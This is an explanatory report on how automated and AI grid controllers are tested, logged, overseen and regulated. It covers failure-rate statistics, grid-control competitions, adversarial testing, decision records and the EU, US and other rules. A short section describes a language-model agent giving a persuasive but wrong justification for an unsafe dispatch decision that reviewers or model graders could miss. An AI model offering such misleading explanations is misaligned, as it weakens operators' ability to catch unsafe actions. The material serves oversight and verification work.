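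Rafy says the perfect score shows only that the software followed its own rules, because the test used the same grid model to identify unsafe actions and to choose which ones to block. TwinGridShield accepted about 30% of the unsafe actions when the true line ratings were 20% lower than those in the model, and about 6% when the demand readings could be wrong by up to 20%.

TwinGridShield also depends on an operator or a separately certified controller, to which it refers the actions it blocks. If the company had no operator, that controller would need the authority to cut off customers on the evening the town's generator breaks down.

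## What can testing and decision records show?

The Greek control-room assistant completed 1,416 test runs without breaking any of its four rules. This is evidence that violations are rare, but it cannot show that they never happen. The strength of the evidence depends on the number of runs, how much they differed from one another, and how well they represented real operation.

### The rule of three

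Let *p* be the chance that a system fails in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance that all *n* of them succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high failure rate would make a long clean record very unlikely. Statisticians usually draw the line at the value of *p* that gives a clean record only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

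*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, for example, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%.

For 1,416 clean runs, the bound is 3/1,416, or about 0.2%. A system that decides every 15 minutes makes 35,040 decisions a year, so a failure rate at that bound would mean about 74 failures a year.

Suppose a grid company will accept, on average, at most one harmful decision in ten years, or one in 350,400 decisions. The company then needs 3 × 350,400 = 1,051,200 trials without a failure, which would take 30 years on the real grid. If one trial failed, the 3 in the formula would become 4.74, and the company would need about 1.66 million trials in total, or 47 years.

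A simulator that ran one trial a second could finish 1.05 million in 12 days. The company could also repeat the trials after each retraining, as it would need to, because a failure-free record applies only to the version tested. But the rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and representative of real operation, and simulated trials often are neither.

### Repeated and rare conditions

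The Greek study's 1,416 runs repeated only 118 tasks. If a task that succeeds once always succeeds, the study has only 118 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.2% (3/1,416) to 2.5% (3/118). The true bound for tasks like these lies between those two figures.

Simulations that run through time have the same problem. In the solar experiment with projection, the voltage stayed within its limits for 604,800 one-second steps, all from a single simulated week. Consecutive seconds are similar, so the experiment contains far fewer than 604,800 independent trials.

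A test can also miss failures that occur only in rare conditions. Suppose a controller always fails when an ice storm coincides with a particular outage, and this combination affects one decision in 10,000. The controller would make about 3.5 harmful decisions a year. A one-month test covers only 2,920 decisions, so even if these cases were spread evenly over the year, there would be a 75% chance that the test included none of them. In reality they would all fall in winter, so a test in June would not find the failure.

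Stress testing deals with this by creating the rare condition on purpose. If the controller passes 300 independent tests in simulated ice storms with that outage, its failure rate in those conditions is probably below 1%. Those conditions affect one decision in 10,000, so they would then cause at most one failure per million decisions, or about one every 29 years. The company learns this from 300 trials instead of a million. But the company also needs a good estimate of how often the condition occurs, and someone has to think of it first.

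### The grid competitions

The largest public tests of learned grid controllers were the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, which the French grid company RTE and its partners held every year from 2019 to 2023. The competitions used grids simulated in *Grid2Op*, RTE's open-source simulator. According to *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026), the first competition used a 14-bus grid, and competitors could only switch lines and rearrange connections inside substations. One winning entry introduced a warning threshold, so that its agent did nothing until a line was heavily loaded, and all later entries copied the threshold.

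*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the harder competition of late 2020, which attracted more than 300 participants. Each agent had to run a simulated grid through 24 different week-long scenarios in five-minute steps. In the robustness track, an automatic opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines. An agent scored 0 if it did no better than one that never acted, and 80 if it completed every week. The remaining 20 points rewarded lower running costs, and no participant earned any.

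The best agent in the robustness track, from the Chinese company Baidu, scored 59.26. There were nine weeks, out of 24, that no agent finished, almost all of them in winter, when demand was high. In a second track, which varied the share of renewable energy, there were seven weeks that no agent finished, all with high shares of renewables.

These results are old, and the agents were research prototypes. The competition is more useful today for what it showed about testing:

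- The ten best teams in each track all simulated an action before taking it. Marot and colleagues concluded that the teams did not fully trust their learned controllers' decisions.
- A simple program that tried 200 useful actions in a simulator came second in the renewables track, with 49.32 points against the winner's 51.06. Without it, the learned controllers' scores would have looked more impressive.
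- One team lost about ten points when the organisers moved from the practice weeks to a hidden set. Its agent had become too closely fitted to the scenarios on which the team had been getting feedback.

A grid company that buys a controller should keep some test scenarios that the vendor never sees, and compare the controller's results on them with a simple program's.

The agents could also see the complete and exact state of the grid at every step, an advantage no control room has.

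### Current benchmarks

Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) built *RL2Grid*, a newer benchmark on the same simulator, with help from grid companies in France, Britain and Germany. An agent has to keep a grid running for a month, and its score is the share of the month that passes before customers lose power or part of the grid becomes isolated. The table shows the best average score among three standard learning algorithms, first alone and then with simple rules based on operators' practice, such as doing nothing while every line is below 95% of its capacity.

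| Simulated grid | Learning alone | With operators' rules |
|---|---|---|
| 14 substations, planned maintenance | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| 36 substations, maintenance and random line losses | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| 118 substations, maintenance | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 118 substations, maintenance, random line losses and batteries | 0.07 | 0.28 |

The rules helped in every case, but on the larger grids the average agent still failed within the first third of the month. The agents used general-purpose algorithms, trained for at most 48 hours and chose from only 50 actions, so specialised agents could do much better. Still, the scores show that success on a 14-bus grid is weak evidence of success on a larger one.

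Survival is also a much weaker requirement than those a real grid must meet. An agent could survive the whole month while overloading lines for short periods. When the researchers trained an agent to respect limits on such overloads, it struggled even on the smallest grid and often exceeded them. The benchmark also uses synthetic data and disconnects lines at random instead of testing every loss that the N-1 rule covers. Marchesini and colleagues list both as gaps to close before anyone deploys such agents.

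Newer benchmarks for language-model agents examine both an agent's answer and how it reached that answer. *PowerBench* (2026) found that leading models did reasonably well on questions about one device but struggled with questions about several. Many failures came after the agent had retrieved the evidence it needed. The benchmark described earlier, in which agents search for dangerous pairs of failures, logs each agent's calculations. Mylonas and colleagues can therefore distinguish the answers an agent submitted from those it had evidence for, and a correct guess gets no credit for evidence.

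### Searching for failures

A fixed set of tests covers only the situations its designers chose. In the 2021 competition, the opponent attacked one line at a time, always from the same ten, for two to eight hours. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) explains that a more aggressive opponent might have made the game unrealistic. These limits were reasonable for a competition, but an agent that survived those attacks might still fail if the grid lost a line outside those ten, or two lines at once.

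An adversarial search looks for the situations that a particular controller handles worst. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) describes attacks on agents that had won prizes in the 2020 competitions, and how one agent was then retrained against such attacks. The main test grid had 36 substations and about 1.9 × 10²¹ possible arrangements of its connections, too many to test them all.

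The attacker can be a learning agent too. In *Adversarial Resilience Learning*, Fischer, Memmen and colleagues (2018) proposed training two neural networks against each other on a simulated grid, one to damage it and the other to protect it. They hoped the attacker would find weaknesses nobody had thought of.

Researchers in Oldenburg, Germany, have continued this work. In the University of Oldenburg's *Putting smart agents through their paces*, group leader Eric Veith gives the example of a street in Vienna where many residents own electric cars. If they all come home and start charging at about the same time, they strain the local grid. The researchers gave this pattern to the attacking agent, which quickly learned to use it. The defending agent then had to find a response. Training from scratch takes several million simulated steps.

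Veith considers tests on a real power grid "hardly feasible" at present, so the evidence comes from simulation. An adversarial search cannot produce a failure rate. Finding a failure shows that it is possible, but not how often it would happen. If the search finds none after 10,000 attempts, the rule of three does not apply, because the attempts were not a representative sample of the grid's normal operation.

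### Running beside the operators

In parallel running, the software receives live data and proposes decisions while operators continue to run the grid. This tests the software with real meters, communication faults and weather, without letting it cause harm.

Testing of this kind is slow, however. A system that decides every 15 minutes makes 8,760 decisions in three months. Even if all of them are sound, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 12 harmful decisions a year. That bound is also optimistic, because neighbouring decisions are too similar to count as independent, as the rule assumes, and three months cover at most one winter.

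Parallel running has another weakness, because it doesn't test the software under the conditions its own decisions would create. Suppose the town's software proposes shutting down the local generator at noon, and the operator keeps it running. By two o'clock, demand has risen to 120 MW, and the software proposes importing 100 MW and generating 20. This second proposal looks good only because the operator rejected the first. If the software had been in charge, the generator would have been off and the town would have had no safe plan. The company could find this mistake by simulating what would have followed from each rejected proposal, but the simulator's errors could again affect the results.

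When the software and the operator choose different plans, the company also needs a way to judge which plan is better, because the operator may be wrong. Recalculating the consequences of both plans is more informative than counting how often the software and the operator agree.

### When the simulator is wrong

A million simulator trials without a failure put an upper bound on the failure rate in that simulator. They are weak evidence about the real grid if the model leaves out something important. Data centres are a large recent example of such an omission.

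In July 2024, a fault occurred on a 230-kilovolt line in the eastern United States, and the protection system cleared it normally. At the same time, 1,500 MW of demand disappeared. According to NERC (2025), the entire loss came from data centres that had switched to their backup systems, at 60 connection points served by 25 substations. Texas had 25 similar events at cryptocurrency mines between November 2023 and January 2025, with losses of 100 to 400 MW each.

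A sudden loss of demand raises frequency and voltage. An ordinary N-1 test of the July fault would have removed the line from the model but left the data centres connected, so it would not have included the larger disturbance, the loss of their demand.

NERC asked grid companies in September 2025 how they dealt with large customers such as data centres, and published the combined answers in March 2026 as the *Aggregated Report on Level 2 Industry Recommendation*. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand* reports that NERC looked at 33,282 MW of data-centre demand already in operation, and that for 25,504 MW of it, or 77%, the companies' models could not predict how the data centres would behave in a disturbance. Felter's *Large Loads Continue to Reshape Power Grid Planning and Operations* adds that companies had recorded little data on how large customers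 behaved during past disturbances, so they had little to correct the models with.

NERC followed this in May 2026 with its highest level of alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). NERC asks grid companies to collect each data centre's protection settings, compare the model with the facility as built, and add the simultaneous loss of many data centres to their lists of possible failures where it is credible. Where possible, they should test a new facility with the voltage raised and lowered by at least 10%. They should also review their studies when a facility changes its use, for example from mining cryptocurrency to training AI. Its recommendations are not mandatory, but companies had to report on their progress by August.

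Until better models exist, engineers testing a controller could run each scenario with all of the data centres staying connected, with half disconnecting and with all disconnecting. If the controller is safe in only one of these cases, its safety depends on an unverified assumption about how many data centres will stay connected.

Language-model agents may eventually also help check models of how equipment responds to disturbances. *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find faults in these models, using quality criteria from grid companies. A mistake in this check could affect every controller that engineers later test with the model.

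### Many AI users at once

Most of these tests examine one controller on a grid where everything else behaves conventionally. In *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (2025), Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, looked at what might happen as more companies adopt AI.

In the simulation, generating companies choose how much power to produce, and aggregators, which are companies that manage the demand of many customers, choose how much to consume. Each company tries to increase its own payoff, but all of them lose when supply and demand do not match. At each step, the program picks one company at random and lets it change its plan. The company usually chooses an option with a high payoff but occasionally a bad one.

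A company with AI can consider every possible option, while a company without it considers only small changes to its current plan. The researchers ran the simulation 50 times each with 1, 3, 6, 10 and 12 AI users of each kind, with 1,000 steps per run. They measured the total benefit to all the companies.

With few AI users, the total rose towards the best possible result and stayed there. As the number of AI users grew, more runs fell to a much worse result because of the size of the rare mistakes. A company limited to small changes can make only a small mistake, which the next company can correct, while a company with every option available can make one so large that the others may be unable to make up for it.

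Tapia and colleagues write that the grid did best only while AI users were a minority, but they do not establish an exact threshold. They are inconsistent about whether the stable case had three or six AI users of each kind.

The researchers also simulated AI that let companies decide faster, communicate more reliably or choose the best option more often. None of these produced the same decline, so the result does not show that AI makes grids worse in general. When the researchers limited AI users to small changes as well, the runs became stable, although the final result was worse than with a few unrestricted AI users. The model has no lines to overload and no cascading failures, and the researchers programmed its AI users to make random mistakes.

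Even so, it shows how a test of one controller could mislead. The first company to adopt the AI would have tested it among cautious neighbours and found nothing wrong. Problems appeared only when many companies used it, and by then each might have passed its own tests. RAND recommends sandboxes, where companies can try AI systems before using them on the grid. To catch this kind of failure, a sandbox would have to run many companies' systems together and repeat the tests as adoption grows.

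### What a decision record has to contain

Testing cannot cover everything, so a company also needs to learn from decisions on the real grid. To replay a decision, engineers need a record of everything that influenced it. The table shows what the town's record might contain for one decision at 18:00.

| Item | Example | What engineers can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements and their times | Demand of 120 MW, read at 17:59:56 | Whether a reading was wrong or too old |
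| Grid model and limits | Two lines in service, rated at 100 MW each | Whether the software used the right limits |
| Forecasts and prices | 122 MW expected at 18:15 | Whether a bad forecast caused the decision |
| Versions and settings | Dispatch program 4.2, checker 1.7 | Whether the approved software was running |
| Alternatives | Import all 120 MW; rejected | Whether the software considered a better plan |
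| Checks and approvals | N-1 test passed at 17:59:58 | Whether someone had switched off a check |
| Command and response | Generator told to produce 20 MW, produced 19.8 | Whether the equipment obeyed |

Decision records need not take much space. For a system that makes a decision every 15 minutes, or 35,040 a year, storing 5,000 eight-byte measurements per decision would take about 1.4 gigabytes a year. Fast events need more detail, because an event like the 22 seconds in which control of the Spanish grid was lost could fall between two decisions. For data centres, NERC wants recorders that run continuously at low resolution and switch to high resolution when a disturbance triggers them.

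A language-model agent needs a longer record, including its instructions, the documents it read, the contents of its memory, and every tool call and its result. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, call this an evidence trace. They surveyed agents that manage computer networks and IT services, and argue that more evidence should be kept when an agent has more authority. But in the research, they found fairly strong evidence about agents that only read data and diagnose faults, and much less about agents that make changes.

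#### Detecting changes to the record

After an accident, someone may want to change the record. A company can make such changes detectable with a hash function, which turns any file into a short code called a fingerprint. Changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the original fingerprint.

Each record includes the fingerprint of the record before it. If someone changes the generator's output in the 18:00 record from 19.8 MW to 20 MW, that record's fingerprint no longer matches the one in the 18:15 record. Correcting the 18:15 record would change its fingerprint as well, so the person would have to alter every later record to hide the change.

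Someone with full control of the files could still rewrite the whole chain. To guard against this, the company can send the latest fingerprint to a regulator or a neighbouring grid company every hour. The recipient doesn't need to see the records, and can later confirm that they have not changed. Numbering the records also helps to reveal missing ones, such as when a day has 95 decisions instead of 96.

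None of this detects information that was false when the software stored it. If a meter reads 10 MW too low, the fingerprint will still match the incorrect reading.

#### What replay cannot prove

If engineers rerun the same software with the recorded inputs and get the same output, the record is complete enough to explain the decision. They can then change one input at a time to see which ones affected the decision. If correcting a demand reading changes the plan, the meter was part of the cause.

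Replaying a decision repeats any mistake in its inputs or limits. If the database holds an outdated rating for one of the town's lines, the software will approve the same unsafe imports in every replay. Engineers can find the error only by comparing the record with an outside source, such as the maintenance crew's notes.

Replay also cannot show what would have happened on the real grid after a different decision. Engineers can simulate the alternative, but the result depends on the model. If the model could not predict how data centres would respond to the original fault, it cannot reliably predict their response to a different switching action.

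An agent built on a language model may produce a different plan when engineers rerun it on the same inputs, because many language models generate text partly at random and the vendor may have withdrawn the version that made the decision. Engineers can still rerun the tools and checks from the stored calls, which lets them verify the plan even if they can't get the agent to produce it again.

### Why an explanation is not enough

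A language-model agent can also write an explanation of its decision, but the explanation can be convincing even when the decision is unsafe. Suppose the town's agent proposes importing 110 MW and writes, "The two lines can carry 200 MW together, so imports of 110 MW leave a wide margin." Every number is correct and the reasoning is clear, but if one line fails, the other is overloaded by 10 MW. A reader would notice this only by redoing the calculation with one line removed.

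Trashchenkov argues that, in power engineering generally, a solution that breaks the laws of physics or an operating limit can come with a well-written explanation, so a person who skims it or another language model that grades it may miss the error. The benchmark therefore recalculates every solution. It did not measure how often human reviewers miss such errors, which a grid company could usefully test with its own operators.

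The *PowerBench* results support the same conclusion. If an agent often finds the right evidence and still reaches the wrong answer, a reviewer cannot approve a decision just because its explanation cites the right measurements.

The Oldenburg researchers take the more promising approach of turning the explanation into something engineers can test. Their software converts a trained agent's strategy into a decision tree, a series of questions such as whether the voltage at a certain point is above a threshold. Engineers can follow the path to any decision and check whether it makes sense or reflects a coincidence in the agent's training data. They can also test values just above and below each threshold, as they would with a conventional protection scheme. These checks apply to the agent's neural network only if the tree makes the same decisions, so engineers would have to verify that too,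 or let the tree control the grid instead.

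## What do laws and standards require now?

Most rules in force in December 2026 require either evidence about a system before it goes into use or a qualified person who is responsible for it. Few require a check of each decision, and the ones that come closest are ordinary grid rules that do not concern AI. The European Union has the most detailed AI law, but its duties for high-risk energy systems do not apply until December 2027.

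### Which energy systems the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems. In energy, these are AI systems used as safety components in running the supply of electricity, gas or heating. A company therefore has to work out whether its software is a safety component, which is not straightforward.

Recital 55 of the Act describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitors and fire-alarm controllers in data centres. On this description, a program that monitors power lines for overloads could qualify, but one that dispatches power stations might not, because a grid cannot run without dispatch. That would be strange, since the dispatch program can do more harm.

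EU lawmakers tried to clarify the definition with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act and took effect on 27 July 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used solely for non-safety aspects of automation or optimisation does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

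Suppose a learned controller decides how much power the town with two lines imports. If it imports all 120 MW and one line fails, the town, including homes with medical equipment, could lose power. On a plain reading of the amended text, the controller is therefore a safety component, even if the vendor describes its purpose as cutting costs, which sounds like optimisation. Recital 55 still supports the opposite conclusion, and no court has had to choose between the two.

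The European Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems in May 2026. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, for a system to count as high-risk, the draft also requires the company using it to be a "critical entity" that its government has designated under a separate EU directive. The same controller could therefore be high-risk at one grid company and exempt at another.

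#### Exemptions that depend on an operator

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples from the draft, shows how much the classification can depend on what people do with the output. The Commission would exempt:

- A tool that warns the control room of a likely outage, because it does not act by itself and an operator decides whether to switch loads.
- A supervised system that forecasts grid imbalances, for example every 15 minutes. The Commission accepts that a bad forecast could lead to poor dispatch and affect the grid's stability, but sees no direct link to harm.
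- A maintenance tool for gas pipelines, because separate safety systems keep working without it.

Other examples are hard to tell apart. A system that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it does so to support decisions about load distribution, stability or shutdown, but not if it does so for an operator to check the anomalies.

The draft also contains a general principle that seems to contradict these examples. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026), an article by the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, because it does not change the system's purpose. The principle and the examples may be consistent if warning an operator and switching loads count as different purposes. In that case, a company that connects its outage warnings directly to the switches has a new system and needs to classify it again. The Commission should make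 this explicit, because a company could otherwise keep an exemption after removing the operator who justified it.

The draft is clearer about agents. Arthur Cox explains that the Commission would assess connected AI systems as a whole when their combined actions serve a high-risk purpose. A vendor could not avoid the rules by splitting an agent into a forecaster, a planner and a program that sends commands. The Commission still labelled the guidelines a draft in September 2026, and its staff may add examples over time.

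The EU AI Act may not cover conventional software. It applies to systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and Commission guidelines from 2025 exclude some well-established optimisation methods. The Act may therefore impose no requirements on the Nordic balancing algorithm or France's zonal controllers, although they act with less human approval than most AI in control rooms.

### What the Act requires of high-risk systems

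The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The articles on logging, human oversight and robustness matter most for automated decisions, and the 2026 amendments left all three unchanged.

#### Robustness

Article 15 requires a provider to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to state the system's accuracy in the instructions. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which may require a backup or a fail-safe plan. If the system keeps learning while in use, the provider must limit the risk that biased outputs will distort the system's later training.

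The EU AI Act sets no maximum failure rate, so one provider could consider one harmful dispatch decision in 10,000 appropriate while another aims for one in a million. For energy systems, Article 43 also lets providers assess their own compliance without an outside body. In North America, PRC-012-2 is stricter and requires owners of remedial action schemes to get approval from a reliability coordinator.

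Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new assessment, but a change that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment does not count as substantial. A provider could therefore describe weekly retraining in advance and carry it out without a new assessment, which avoids a four-month review of every version. The exception relies heavily on the provider's ability to predict what retraining will do.

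Article 25 gives buyers some protection against vendor secrecy. A company that supplies an AI model or component for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the provider the information and technical access needed to comply. The duty does not cover free and open-source components but does cover general-purpose models, such as the large language models inside agents.

#### Logging

Article 12 is the closest the Act comes to requiring evidence about individual decisions. A high-risk system must automatically log events throughout its life so that people can identify risky situations and monitor its operation. Providers and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months.

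For energy systems, the Act does not list what each log entry must contain. A log could show that the controller changed a generator's output at 18:00 but omit the line rating the controller relied on, so engineers could not replay the decision. Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs. A failure in February might result from a change made the previous July, and the July logs may no longer exist by then.

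Logging does not stop a harmful decision either. No article requires an independent program to check each command before it reaches the equipment, although a provider could use such a check to meet Article 15.

#### Human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design a high-risk AI system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, watch for anomalies, resist automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

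Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems to suit each system's risks, autonomy and context. A person does not have to approve every decision, so a controller that acts within limits under supervision could comply. An unsupervised controller is much harder to reconcile with Article 14, and the Act does not let a company replace human oversight with a mathematical proof or a runtime check.

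A stop button also has limited value in a collapse like Spain's in 2025, which was too fast for manual switching.

### Late deadlines and unfinished standards

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendments moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the energy uses described above, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. Lawmakers blamed the delay on missing standards and on governments that were slow to set up the necessary authorities.

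Systems already in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities must still comply by August 2030, according to McCann FitzGerald. The exemption covers a whole product model, so a vendor that lawfully installs one controller in November 2027 could sell identical copies for years without meeting the new requirements.

A vendor that discovers a weakness in an exempt controller may therefore have a reason to leave it alone, because fixing it could require a design change that makes the whole Act apply to that product. It is unclear under the amendments whether retraining alone counts as a design change.

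The missing standards matter because they are supposed to turn words such as "appropriate" into something engineers can test. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially recognised, is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one harmonised standard in October 2026, on quality management for companies that provide AI systems. Quality management concerns how a company organises its work, so a company could follow this standard and still not know how often its controller may fail.

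The drafts that deal more directly with automated decisions are unfinished. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists one on logging, transparency and human oversight and another on accuracy and robustness. According to DIN (2026), the German national standards body, public comment in Germany on the draft for risk management closed on 11 November 2026.

These standards apply to AI in every sector, and a grid may need more. Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that frameworks such as the AI Act focus on assessing whether systems are safe and trustworthy, and need to be specialised further for critical systems. For dispatch, that could mean specifying which failures to simulate and the maximum age of a measurement.

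Each EU country must have at least one AI regulatory sandbox running by 2 August 2027. Companies can use these sandboxes to test systems under supervision, following a plan agreed with the authorities, sometimes in real conditions.

### What NERC's standards cover

NERC's mandatory standards apply to the high-voltage grid across most of North America. Their subjects include balancing, transmission operations, protection, staff training and cybersecurity. None is specifically about decisions made by AI. NERC's 2024 white paper recommends that operators keep the final say, but it is not binding.

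Several standards still affect what AI may do, because they apply regardless of which software a company uses.

PER-003 requires companies to staff their real-time operating positions with NERC-certified operators. NERC's glossary defines a system operator as an individual at a control centre, and an operating instruction as a command from operating personnel. Software can calculate and send routine targets, as it already does in automatic generation control, but a company cannot meet PER-003 by certifying a program.

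**The state of the grid.** Under TOP-001, transmission companies must ensure that a person or software assesses the grid at least every 30 minutes, including what would happen after possible failures. This provides a check on automated decisions because the assessment covers the grid's condition regardless of who or what caused it. If software imported 120 MW into the hypothetical town, the next assessment should reveal that losing a line would cause an overload, but the town could be exposed for up to half an hour before then. The European rule that companies simulate failures every 15 minutes provides the same check with a shorter delay.

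TOP-010 requires companies to have procedures for handling poor data and a monitor that alerts operators when the alarm software fails. FirstEnergy's operators had no such alert when their alarms failed in 2003. An automated controller needs the same protection. Because the standard directs the alert to operators, a company without them would have to send it to something that can switch the controller to its fallback.

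**Software changes.** CIP-010, a cybersecurity standard, requires companies to record the approved configuration of important control computers and authorise changes to it. The records help establish which version was running when something went wrong. But the required checks concern security, so a retrained neural network could pass all of them and still dispatch the grid worse than the old one.

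NERC can issue an alert about a new risk faster than it can write a standard, as it did for data centres in May 2026. The recommendations in such an alert are not mandatory, so NERC could use one to learn what companies are doing about automated decisions, but the alert would not oblige them to verify anything.

### New York and Connecticut

Some US states are still trying to find out where companies use AI. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities, including electricity, gas and water companies, to report twice a year on their use of AI. According to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, officials described the order as one of the first of its kind in the United States. They want to know how companies use AI and which types they use, such as machine learning or generative AI.

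Companies had 60 days to file their first reports, which put the deadline in mid-November. National Grid, which supplies electricity and gas in the state, promised to provide its inventory. No filings had appeared in news coverage by early December.

The uses WXXI mentions (inspections, models of power cuts and customer service) don't give AI direct control of the grid. But Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, says regulators worry about new risks to critical infrastructure as companies use AI to manage more of their work. The commission plans to use the reports to decide what further rules it needs.

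An inventory is a sensible first step, because a regulator cannot set requirements for systems it does not know about. Its value will depend on how detailed its entries are. For example, a regulator could not tell from the entry "machine learning for voltage control" whether the software recommends settings to an operator or changes them itself.

In October 2026, Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, and the state's consumer counsel, Claire Coleman, petitioned the state regulator to review AI in the electricity, gas and water systems (Keller, 2026, *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use*). They want details including the level of human oversight and the protocols for each AI system, as well as information about outside vendors, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*.

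The petition places no duty on companies unless the regulator acts on it. Even then, a company could truthfully report that an operator oversees its system without showing how many errors the operator catches.

### Britain, the cyber agencies and China

In May 2025, Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, published guidance on the ethical use of AI. Ofgem asks companies to match their governance and human oversight to the risks of each use. The guidance is voluntary and adds no duties beyond those in companies' licences and existing law. It may still matter after an accident, because a company that ignored it would have to explain why.

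In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain and several other countries published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. This guidance is also voluntary, but more specific. It advises companies to test AI before using it, keep people involved in important decisions and make sure equipment can keep running safely if the AI fails. The agencies strongly advise against using language models to make safety decisions. Following that advice would rule out giving an agent authority to relax a line limit, but would still allow an agent to gather evidence for an operator.

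China does more to promote AI in energy than to regulate it. A government plan from September 2025 aims to have at least five specialised large models in extensive use across the energy industry by 2027. The 51 priority uses named in May 2026 followed from the same policy. Targets like these measure adoption and don't require companies to pass any test before an AI system takes control.

China's rules for generative AI, in force since 2023, cover services for the public and do not apply to an agent that a grid company uses only internally. Its older regulations on grid dispatch apply to control rooms. They require the people on duty to be trained and certified, and they establish who is responsible when a dispatcher gives an order. Gao Hongchao's complaint that the law cannot assign responsibility for an AI tool's errors is about cases where nobody gives an order.

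### Safety standards for control equipment

Engineers can use IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic and programmable safety equipment, to decide how reliable an automatic safety function needs to be. It has four safety integrity levels. For equipment that has to act at most once a year, level 2 allows a chance of failure between one in 1,000 and one in 100 each time. If the scheme that disconnects the hypothetical town's factory met this level and a line failed once a year, the scheme would fail to act at most once a century on average. The standard also covers how engineers specify, write and test the software, because a design error can make a device fail even when all its parts work. The standard fits AI poorly, and its tables advise against using AI to correct faults at level 2 and above. A 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, is more flexible and sorts AI technology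 into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for the first class, the second needs extra measures, and no sufficient measures are yet known for the third. The report offers guidance but sets no requirements, which a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply. The certification company DNV also has a recommended practice for assuring systems that contain AI.

IEC 61508 requires much more precise evidence than the AI Act does, but it suits a function with a narrow job, such as disconnecting a factory when a line fails. Failure is harder to define for dispatch software, which must weigh cost against several risks every few minutes. A company could apply the standard to the runtime check instead, because blocking any command that breaks a listed limit is a narrow job.

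### Nuclear plants that need no operator action

US nuclear regulation offers a different way to reduce reliance on operators, starting with the plant's physical design. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's new licensing rules, called Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains that Part 53 is an optional, less prescriptive alternative to the two older routes to a licence.

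The commission's October 2024 proposal for Part 53 included a category for plants that need no operator action to stay safe. To qualify, an applicant would have to show that the plant could keep radiation within limits during an accident without human action. The safety features would also have to withstand plausible human mistakes. The plant's operators could then work under a general licence instead of individual licences from the commission. They would still monitor the reactor and be able to shut it down.

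The regulator relaxes the rules about operators only after the applicant proves that safety does not depend on the operator. The proof does not require the control software to make good decisions. If the reactor shuts down and cools itself after any mistake, a bad decision may cost money without endangering the public.

Most of a grid cannot meet that test. A reactor can reach a safe state by shutting down, but a grid that shuts down has failed, and people may die without heating or medical equipment. Some local equipment could still meet the test. If a battery's hardware limits it to 5 MW and the nearby line always has 10 MW to spare, no command from the battery's controller can overload that line.

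### Rules that need a person

The main binding rules differ in the evidence they demand.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Evidence about the system | Evidence about single decisions | Role for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk energy systems | Applies from 2 December 2027 | Provider's own assessment | Logs, kept for at least six months | Must be able to oversee and stop the system |
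| NERC standards | In force | Control of software changes; review of remedial action schemes | Indirect: assessment of the grid every 30 minutes | Certified operators in real-time positions |
| New York's order | In force | Reports on AI use twice a year | None reported | None reported |
| China's dispatch regulations | In force | No test specific to AI | No check specific to AI | Certified staff on duty |
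| US Part 53 | In force, optional | Safety case for the plant | Not the basis of the licence | Reduced in the 2024 proposal if the plant needs no operator action |

Regulators have good reasons to insist on a human operator. They can confirm that an operator exists, is certified and has the authority to intervene, but they have no agreed way to confirm that a runtime check is good enough to replace one. An operator may also be able to handle a situation the engineers never considered, and can explain what happened when something goes wrong.

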